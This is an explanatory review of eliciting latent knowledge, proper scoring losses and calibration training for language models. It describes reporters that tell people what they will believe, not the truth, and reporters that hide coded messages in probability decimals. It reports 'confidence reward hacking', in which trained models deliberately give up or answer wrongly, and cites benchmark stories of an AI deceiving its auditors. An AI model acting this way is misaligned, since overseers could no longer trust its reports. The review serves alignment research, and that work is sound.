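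The simplest candidate is a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. A human simulator has to model how people understand the world, whereas a translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's latent state. The penalty therefore favours the translator if the predictor's model is fairly small. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. A translator can be simple if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but if it represents molecules, atoms or fields instead, the translator may have to be very complex even to report how many people are in a room. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the full pattern of each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only needs rules for how the objects behave,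 and these grow more slowly.

A penalty on computation time rests on a similar intuition. The predictor has already worked out the situation, so the translator could look up an answer, while the simulator has to reason through the human model. But the predictor's model has 10¹³ variables, and looking up an answer may mean combining very many of them. If the training questions require only easy reasoning in human terms, the simulator takes the same amount of time however large the predictor becomes, so at some point it is faster than the translator. Questions that require harder reasoning might reverse this, but only if the translator can answer them and the simulator can't. A question about an encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, and leave open whether a clever choice of training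 questions could give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

A time penalty also affects the probabilities. Further computation is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A reporter that has reached 90% can lower its expected log loss by at most 0.325, so if settling the question would add more than that to the penalty, it should stop and state 90%. Its answers can still be calibrated, but they will distinguish less well between plans.

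The most specific of these penalties uses the order of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, whereas the translator can read what happened to the diamond from earlier steps. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long afterwards. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip in view of the camera. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give the reporter only the random numbers from which the predictor generates its latent state. The reporter would have to redo any part of the computation it relied on, and the penalty would count the time this takes.

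The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If the chance of theft at that moment is 50%, a translator, which reports whether the diamond is actually safe, has to keep computing or state 50% and get a log loss of 0.693. A reporter that predicts what people will think can state nearly 100% and get a loss close to zero, since people will write "safe" whatever the robber does.

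Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator's dictionary fits only one predictor, but a human simulator gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables at random and answering nonsense if they weren't as expected, so that it too worked with only one predictor. It would have to store a description of the predictor to run the check, but even an enormous predictor has a short description if a few simple rules generate it, as with the laws of physics.

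The conditions behind these counterexamples can all hold at once. The Alignment Research Center listed them in its contest announcement and asked for strategies that would work even if all of them held. It also suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and that the loss would need a term that depends on the reporter's structure as well as its answers.

If they had to deal with a powerful predictor at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This requires only one honest reporter. But the highest probability of tampering that any reporter gives tends to be too high, even if each reporter is calibrated. Choosing the reporters that agree with one another would be worse, because human simulators could easily be the majority.

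### A plausible story picked at random

When a hacked vault and a safe one produce identical footage, only the translator gives different answers for the two. Some contest entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the latent state. The Alignment Research Center responded with the random-seed reporter, whose answers also vary, but for reasons unrelated to the hacking. It samples worlds from the human simulator's probabilities and is nearly as simple and fast as the simulator.

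A proper loss can expose this randomness if it scores each answer separately. Both log loss and Brier loss are convex in the stated probability, so the average loss of two different reports is higher than the loss of their average. If a diamond is safe and a reporter states 20% or 80% at random, its average Brier loss is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a steady 50%. The corresponding log losses are 0.916 and 0.693. Under Brier loss, randomness unrelated to the label raises the average loss by the variance of the reports, which is highest when the reporter answers yes or no at random.

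The table shows the expected Brier loss in the informative cases, where the predictor is 90% sure and correct 90% of the time, while an observer can't tell.

| Reporter | Each yes or no scored separately | Share of yeses over many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Random-seed reporter | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A human simulator that states 50% has a loss of 0.25. The random-seed reporter has a much higher loss when we score its answers one at a time. If we average its answers first, the share of yeses comes to 50%, and its loss is the same as the simulator's. Averaging stops the loss from penalising a correct translator for the predictor's uncertainty, as an earlier section explained, but it also means we can't use the loss to detect a reporter that has turned a person's uncertainty into random stories.

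Scoring answers separately also has limited power. If the footage makes a person 99% sure, nearly all the worlds the random-seed reporter could pick give the same answer, so the randomness adds only about 0.01 to its Brier loss. People mostly label cases like these. The method also fails if the random-seed reporter picks its worlds using the best-inference reporter's probabilities, because its loss in the informative cases then falls to 0.18, the same as the translator's.

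Several contest entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system, for example one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's latent state. Random stories would be of little help, but a reporter could hide information in its answers. It could encode a message in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't answer, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. It could also use the third and fourth decimal places of its probabilities as a code, so that each report carries one of a hundred messages. This changes each probability by less than 0.01, so the expected Brier loss rises by less than 0.0001. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would remove the code.

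### Scoring answers together

In the robber example from the 2021 report, the plans contain an innocuous-looking step that helps to corrupt the camera. The translator gives tampering 49% and a successful defence 1%, and the simulator gives each about 25%. If people could find out what happened, log loss on the individual answers would be enough to tell the reporters apart, because the simulator would have an excess loss of 0.135 on the tampering question and 0.241 on the defence question. But people can't label these cases when the screen shows a diamond, and 25% for each looks reasonable to them.

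The reporters also differ in how their two answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues treat tampering and a successful defence as independent in the predictor's model. The simulator gets its answers by explaining footage in which the diamond looks safe. Either event would explain that footage, so if one of them happened, there is no need to assume the other. A person thinks each has a 1% chance beforehand, which makes the chance of both only 0.5% once the diamond looks safe. The predictor expects the diamond to look safe about half the time, so the simulator's overall probability for both is about 0.25%. (The 2021 report gives 0.5% here, apparently because it leaves out the last step.)

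| What happens | Translator | Simulator | Independent events with the simulator's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering and a successful defence | 0.5% | 0.25% | 6.2% |
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% | 18.7% |
| Successful defence only | 0.5% | 24.6% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% | 56.4% |

The translator's answers imply a 1% chance of a successful defence whether or not there was tampering, while the simulator's imply a 33% chance without tampering and 1% with it. A loss on single answers can't measure this difference because it depends only on the totals. The last column shows a case where the simulator's totals of about 25% are correct but the events are independent. Its single answers would then have no excess loss, but a log loss on its joint answers would exceed the minimum by 0.16.

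Christiano and colleagues turn this into a check that needs no labels. They would collect many plans with the suspicious step, sample latent states from the predictor's forecast, and have the reporter say for each whether there was tampering, whether the diamond was safe, and whether it looked safe. The counts give a joint distribution, and a person assigns a penalty for how implausible it is. People expect the diamond to look safe in 2% of these plans, but the predictor's figure is about 50%. When the predictor's figure is higher, as it is here, a human simulator makes tampering and the diamond being safe look more negatively correlated than they are, so the penalty should apply to negative correlations. When the predictor's figure is lower, the penalty should apply to positive correlations.

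A real vault might have the resources for only one of the two actions, so an honest reporter's answers could also show some negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues expect the correlation to be stronger in the simulator's answers. But a penalty on negative correlation compares the answers with what a person finds plausible instead of what happened, so it isn't a proper loss. A reporter that exaggerates in the opposite direction may receive the lowest penalty.

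A reporter could cheat by starting from the simulator's distribution and shifting probability until the correlation disappears. In the example, it could raise the chance of both events to 8.4% and lower the chance of each one occurring without the other to 20.6%. The diamond would still look safe in half the plans, and the two events would be independent. But the reporter would put the chance of a successful defence at 29%, when the predictor puts it at 1%. It could make similar changes for other groups of questions that people might check, without ever changing the forecast of the footage.

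To do this, the reporter has to learn in which direction people misjudge the footage, which seems to require running the predictor on many plans. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way that takes less computation. Suppose the predictor's model is 10¹² times the size of the human one. A model only twice the size of the human one might be enough to identify many of the mistakes people make, and the reporter could run it many times with much less computation than translating from the full predictor would take.

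They consider the question open. A reporter that answers questions about one plan has no access to the other plans a person will compare it with, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. They compare this to questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. Complexity theory proves that a weak questioner can verify far more from two witnesses who can't communicate than from one. For some set of checks, honest translation might therefore be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation. But they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough on their own to determine the truth.

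## How well does this training work on language models?

The best evidence on proper losses in language models comes from a task different from the reporter's. Researchers train a model to answer a question and state the probability that its answer is correct, and a program checks the answer against an answer key. These experiments test whether proper losses produce calibrated probabilities in real networks, but they can't test whether a model would reveal something people can't check, because the correct answers were already known.

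Unlike a reporter, a model that states confidence in its own answer also controls which event the loss scores, because it chooses the answer. It could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and be perfectly calibrated. A reporter doesn't have this option, because it has to give the probability that the diamond is safe, and its output doesn't affect whether the diamond is safe.

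Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed. For questions with an answer key, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This correctness-only reward does not penalize wild guesses or depend on the model's stated confidence.

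### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence p, it gets 1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

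q² − (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when the model states p = q, so for any given answer, the model scores highest by stating the true probability that the answer is correct. The first term grows with q, so among answers given with their true probabilities, the one most likely to be correct scores highest.

Some proper losses would make the first term behave differently. The table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence under four reward functions. The top row is for a deliberately wrong answer.

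| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier term alone | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the Brier term alone, writing nonsense at 0% confidence scores as well as giving an answer that is certain to be true, and better than giving an answer that might be wrong. With a correctness reward and log loss, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct still scores better by writing nonsense. At a stated confidence of 1%, a correct answer gets 1 more for correctness than a wrong one, but its log loss is 4.61 instead of 0.01, so it scores lower overall. The Brier loss is only 0.98 higher for the correct answer, which therefore still scores slightly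 better than the wrong one.

In general, the correctness reward must be at least L(p, yes) − L(p, no) for every confidence p. For Brier loss this gap is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Damani and colleagues therefore prove their result only for bounded gaps. Even with a bounded gap, the correctness reward needs enough weight, as the column with twice the Brier loss shows.

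The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model reasoned in writing, gave an answer, analyzed its doubts in writing, and stated how confident it was. A second experiment used 15,000 math problems.

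For comparison, they trained the same model with the correctness-only reward. They then used log loss to train another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct from the question and the first model's response.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
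| None (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| The same, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
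| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the subject the model was trained on, RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. On other datasets, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Training only for correctness made it about twice as far off, which was worse than no training.

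Much of the gain comes from the model stating lower confidence overall. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model had a Brier loss of 0.37, which equals its error rate, as it would if the model always stated 100%. RLCR reduced the loss to 0.21. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% for every answer would have a loss of 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the improvement comes from distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

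AUROC measures this ability directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. RLCR reached 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 on mathematics. The classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics with the same calibration error, so an owner choosing between plans would have preferred it there.

The calibration error of 0.03 is also a best case. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with other models, RLCR's error was 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, and with the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training.

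The written analysis of doubts contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also tried rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then made this model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. Such a reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, for the same reason that a fixed loss for "don't know" would remove finer differences in confidence from a reporter's answers.

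### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to stop a model from choosing easy events is to fix its answer first. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's answer to a question as given and trains only the few words in which the model states its confidence. The model can no longer gain by answering badly, so the reward needs no correctness term and the loss can be logarithmic.

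The reward is the log loss with its sign reversed. To keep it finite, the paper clips p to between 0.001 and 0.999, then rescales the reward to run from −1 to 1. (The printed formula for wrong answers has a minimum where this clipping needs a maximum.) The paper proves that the best policy under this reward is perfectly calibrated, which follows from the properness of log loss. Clipping affects only beliefs within 0.001 of 0 or 1.

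The model's answer scale matters more. The model answers with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the reward treats as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. To minimize its expected log loss, the model should answer 9 for any belief between about 85% and 98%, and 10 only above that. Even the best possible policy would therefore be slightly miscalibrated. By symmetry, an owner who asked about theft would get the answer 1 whether the risk was 3% or 14%, and the decision to hire a guard who costs 2% of the diamond's value would depend on whether the answer was 0 or 1.

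Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Self-consistency had a higher calibration error, 0.11, even though it uses ten reasoning attempts per question. Four other models had calibration errors between 0.03 and 0.15 after training.

The trained model then answered multiple-choice questions from two new subjects. On medical questions, its calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.45 before training. On common-sense questions, it was 0.29, no better than the 0.28 before training, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Across RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, calibration error ranges from 0.02 to 0.23 on the subjects used in training and from 0.11 to 0.29 on other subjects. These models had at most nine billion parameters, probably far fewer than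 the leading systems of 2026, and larger models might do better or worse.

### Differences the theory did not predict

The two methods differ in model, data, loss and what they train, so their results don't show which loss is better. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen rewards in otherwise similar training runs, always training the answers together with the confidence. They derive a condition close to that of Damani and colleagues, but also allow the bonus for a correct answer to depend on the stated confidence. Their condition requires that the loss be proper and that a correct answer with a confidence near zero earn at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. When a reward breaks the second requirement, the model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly,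 which they call confidence reward hacking.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training. "Reduced HotpotQA" is HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Brier or log alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
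| Correctness and log | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log | 65.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% |

Rewarding Doubt uses log loss alone but never trains the answers, so the zeros in the second row aren't evidence against it. The fifth row shows that log loss can be safe even when the answers are trained. At the weight used in that row, the correctness reward is large enough to offset the gap for any confidence above about half a percent, the lowest the model could state.

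In the exploited runs, the model gave up selectively. Tan and colleagues print eight responses to one question from the run with twice the Brier loss. Six are "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0, and the other two are guesses of "Hog" with confidences of 60 and 70. The runs in which the model gave up on everything had the lowest Brier losses, close to zero. A model can therefore achieve a low loss and near-perfect calibration while telling its owner nothing, unless somebody else sets the questions.

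The theory explains which rewards a model could exploit, but not which ones models exploited in practice. On the unreduced HotpotQA, no model gave up much under the mixed rewards, even though a third of the answers were wrong. In theory, doubling the Brier loss should be less dangerous than adding log loss, because giving up raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier loss, but below 65% with log loss. This held for Qwen2.5-3B. But Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, kept its accuracy with log loss (42%, against 40% with correctness only) and fell to 30% with twice the Brier loss, giving up on two thirds of the hard questions.

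Damani and colleagues had seen a similar inconsistency with a reward that combined correctness and log loss. In an artificial game, a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Trained with this reward, it soon declined to answer every time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the same reward kept answering, though its accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with RLCR. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model happens to write, so it can't reinforce nonsense answers with zero confidence, however well they score, if the model never writes them.

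A reward can lower accuracy even when it gives the model no incentive to fail. Qwen3-4B gave up on 6% of the hard questions in reduced HotpotQA after correctness-only training and on 25% after training with RLCR's reward. On DeepMath, the reward that punished overconfidence most severely cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on medium problems from 39.4% to 22.6%. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a reward favours low-confidence responses early in training, when the model is still overconfident. Those responses are wrong more often, so the model has fewer correct ones to learn from.

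Strict properness didn't guarantee calibration either. One of their rewards is strictly proper but barely penalizes overconfidence. When an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 100% instead of 40% lowers the expected reward by 0.04, compared with 0.36 under RLCR. After training with this reward, Gemma 4 E2B had a calibration error of 0.39. In the same experiment, the other strictly proper rewards that a model can't exploit led to errors between 0.06 and 0.10. This is one of the few points where the choice among strictly proper losses clearly mattered. The best report was the same under all of them, so the difference came from the size of the penalty.

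Log loss and Brier loss perform about equally well once their weights are safe. Gemma 4 E2B reached 43.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10 with the lightly weighted log loss, and 41.9% and 0.07 with RLCR's Brier-based reward. Differences this small could easily come from chance, because training was erratic. In several runs, the stated confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy rose. The model was apparently using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, since it would write that a source directly confirmed its answer and then state a confidence of 10. Most of these runs went normally when the researchers repeated them.

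### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with a probability can leave out most of what a model believes. If a reporter gives a 40% probability that the diamond is in a robber's pack, the owner would also want to know where else it might be. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers to each question, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss of the three probabilities. A correct answer adds more to the reward than its share of the Brier loss can subtract, so the model gains no reward by including answers it can tell are wrong.

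On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be right at once, the model's three diagnoses included 0.77 correct ones on average. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR included 0.65 because they often repeated each other, and they used more than twice as much text. The first of the model's three diagnoses had a calibration error of 0.01, but it was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the new training raised both the number of correct solutions and the accuracy of the first one, but the first solution's calibration error was still 0.37.

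The method did worst on reduced HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer and the model often lacks the information to find it. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%. It should have left most of the probability unassigned, because the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

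The model starts with a strong tendency to make probabilities add up to one, and Puri and colleagues report that it did not explore enough during training to unlearn it. The reward doesn't cause this tendency, since the Brier loss on each probability is proper. If three answers each have a 9% chance and the model states 33% for each, it loses about 0.06 in expected reward. A reporter head that outputs a number directly would be easier to correct, because the slope of the loss shows which way to move the number even if the head has never produced a better one.

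### Estimating another model's chances

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had earlier used ordinary supervised training instead of having a model state its own confidence. They graded a model's answers as correct or incorrect and trained on the grades to predict the probability that an answer was correct. About a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the methods they compared it with. Adapting the model's internal features worked better than training a small classifier on fixed ones. They also found that many models could estimate other models' uncertainty in addition to their own, so this is the closest of these experiments to training a separate reporter.

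Bani-Harouni and colleagues include a comparison that resembles a reporter head. A small network reads the language model's internal activations for a question and its answer, and learns from graded examples whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA this probe had a lower calibration error than Rewarding Doubt for all five language models, although Rewarding Doubt usually separated correct answers from wrong ones better. (The two methods judged answers to slightly different prompts, and for one model the probe's answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 42%, so the comparison is rough.)

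The probe was less reliable on new subjects. Its calibration error was 0.21 on the medical questions and 0.48 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for Rewarding Doubt. A simpler probe that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an error of 0.10 on that dataset and 0.38 on others. A probe can therefore be very well calibrated on the kind of case it was trained on but poorly calibrated on others.

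The success of outside estimators also limits what we can infer from good calibration. Damani and colleagues' classifier read only the question and the response, not the first model's activations, yet on the subject it was trained on, it was as well calibrated as RLCR or nearly so. It could have learned, for example, that questions with missing paragraphs usually get wrong answers. A model that gives calibrated confidence in its own answers may be using the same outward signs, so its calibration doesn't prove that it used what it internally represents as true, which a direct translator would have to do.

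### Calibrated to the answer key

These models learn the probability that a grader will accept an answer. In the HotpotQA experiment, a program accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the answer key. A model that was certain which company the question meant, but unsure whether the key included the word "Limited", would have scored best on average by stating a probability below 100%. In Rewarding Doubt's trivia experiment, the program accepted answers that shared enough words with the key, so the best probability to state could be different for a model with the same belief.

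With a good key, such differences are small, and the probability of being accepted is close to the probability of being right. For the SmartVault, the key would be human labels, which would include the learnable mistakes that hacked cameras cause. None of these experiments separates out the questions where the model knows the key is wrong. A model that reports its beliefs would score almost the same in all of them as one that predicts the key's answers. Distinguishing the two requires other experiments, such as tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to give untruthful answers.

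## Do the reports stay calibrated where nobody can check them?

Training lowers the average loss over the labelled cases. If one kind of case makes up a share w of them, it contributes w times its expected loss to that average. For cases nobody can check, w is zero, so the reporter's answers don't change the average and strict properness doesn't constrain them. The reporter will still state a probability in such a case, but the number depends on how the network generalises, including which of several reporters with the same average loss training happened to produce.

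### How a good average can hide a bad group

Calibration is also measured as an average over many cases. Suppose a reporter gives each of 10,000 plans a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and 9,900 diamonds survive. The reporter is calibrated, but all 100 losses may come from the only 100 plans that repeatedly access one memory location, in which case those plans were certain to fail and the rest were certain to work.

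Suppose a group makes up a share s of the cases where the reporter gives probability p. Even if every diamond in the group is lost, the reporter is calibrated overall as long as the remaining diamonds survive with frequency p/(1 − s). This is possible whenever s is at most 1 − p, because a frequency can't exceed 1. For example, up to a tenth of the cases given 90% could be certain losses, and the reporter could still be calibrated overall.

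If the labels are correct, a reporter that separates the two groups has a slightly lower loss. In the example, the log loss falls from 0.056 to 0 and the Brier loss from 0.0099 to 0. A reporter that doesn't separate them loses its calibration when the mix of cases changes. If 30% of the plans the owner later considers use the memory location, only 70% of the diamonds given a 99% chance of surviving will survive.

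A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration within each of many overlapping groups, and it needs labels from every group. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's risk is below 1% takes about 300 labeled plans, even if none of them fails. When the group is plans whose tampering nobody can detect, people can't identify its members or label them correctly.

### Tests that withhold the answers

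To see what a reporter does without labels, researchers withhold some known answers from training and test the reporter against them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears, such as saying that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 sets of questions.

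Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the model's activations, one layer per probe. In the main test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The best probe was a logistic regression, in effect a very small reporter head trained with log loss. Its AUROC for separating true statements from false ones averaged 0.79. A probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions reached 0.87, and one trained to copy Bob's answers reached 0.53, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two. When the name changed but the questions did not get harder, it recovered 89%.

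On Alice's questions, the model's output matches the correct answer, so the labels cannot determine which one a probe learns to predict. When Bob's name appeared, probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A good score on Alice's easy questions did not reliably show which of the two a supervised probe would follow. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer.

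These results concern only ranking. A probe that gave every true statement 99% and every false one 98% would be badly calibrated despite a perfect AUROC.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test closer to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three print statements serve as sensors for shine, hardness and the vault's contents. The robber may leave behind an equally hard rock, and other code may overwrite the function that describes the contents. In a set of trusted programs, the sensors are always right. In the untrusted programs, all three may indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone.

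Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the sensor readings. Then, without any labels for the untrusted programs, they looked for a probe that scores real diamonds above faked ones. One of their best methods trained the probe to recognise when the sensors disagree, because failed tampering often makes them disagree. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond programs.

The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors instead. Probes trained with log loss on the trusted stories alone had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones, even though the trusted labels matched what GPT-4 gave as the truth and the loss was proper. On a fourth dataset, about whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, no method beat the simplest baselines.

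Roger and colleagues state that none of their probing techniques produces a calibrated probe. Even a probe calibrated for the training mix would have been miscalibrated on their validation set, because faked cases made up 10% of the untrusted diamond programs in training but 40% in validation. They wanted enough faked cases for a precise measurement. Changing only the mix leaves AUROC the same on average, but it changes how often predictions with a given probability come true.

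### What later tests added

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used Alice and Bob again to test anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on trusted questions and flags cases that look different, but it doesn't state an answer. In the 2023 experiments, detectors had separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that those detectors had partly relied on the names, so they used 16 names for each character and tested on names that the detector had not seen in training. Detection improved on almost none of the question sets and became much worse on many.

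The results also depended on the model. The table shows the average AUROC over their detectors.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Testing the method on city populations with Mistral would not have shown that, with Llama, it does no better than guessing.

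Johnston and colleagues also noticed that, in one set of science questions, over 99% of the easy items were labeled "true" and over 99% of the hard items were labeled "false". A reporter that gave every item a 99% probability of being true would be almost perfectly calibrated on the easy items and wrong about nearly every hard one.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy labelled cases and methods that use no labels. The first group includes a probe trained with log loss on simple comparisons and then applied to harder tasks. On school mathematics problems, adding to the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution had a much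 smaller effect. In another test, the methods judged whether politicians' statements were true, and nearly all followed a statement's political leaning more closely than its truth.

The test most relevant to calibration mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the total variance in the scores came from the mathematics. That share is about 50% if scores vary equally on both kinds of statement. It stayed below 60% for every method tested, even though some reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Scores on unanswerable questions were therefore nearly as extreme as scores on answerable ones. The share measures spread rather than calibration error, and Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic,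 but this is the closest these tests come to checking confidence within a separate group of cases.

Other recent work measures success without using probabilities. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label examples itself and finds that this is no better than guessing when the desired answer is a private preference for poems that mention the sun. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its tests and lists accuracy, detection rate, false positive rate and consistency as its measures.

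None of these experiments reports a calibration error for cases like Bob's hard questions or the faked diamonds. The closest figures are for RLCR on unfamiliar datasets, but nobody had trained that model to give untruthful answers.

### Thresholds or probabilities

Researchers may have neglected calibration because they doubt it is needed. Roger and colleagues used a measure that needs no threshold, but also showed how to set one without labels. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of diamond programs whose sensors all indicated a diamond, and assumed that the curve with lower scores belonged to the fakes. They chose a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes. For their two best probes, it let through 3.8% and 3.5% of them. They warn that real cases may form more than two clusters.

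One researcher, asked whether work on elicitation should report calibration, replied that even uncalibrated elicitation would be valuable. The researcher argued that most classifiers built on language models are miscalibrated outside their training data, and that developers do not trust the stated probabilities. Instead, developers work out how many false alarms they can tolerate, set a threshold to match, and use adversarial testing to see whether it catches enough of the bad cases. The researcher also doubted that anyone could be confident of good calibration, because labelled cases that resemble the ones that matter are so hard to collect.

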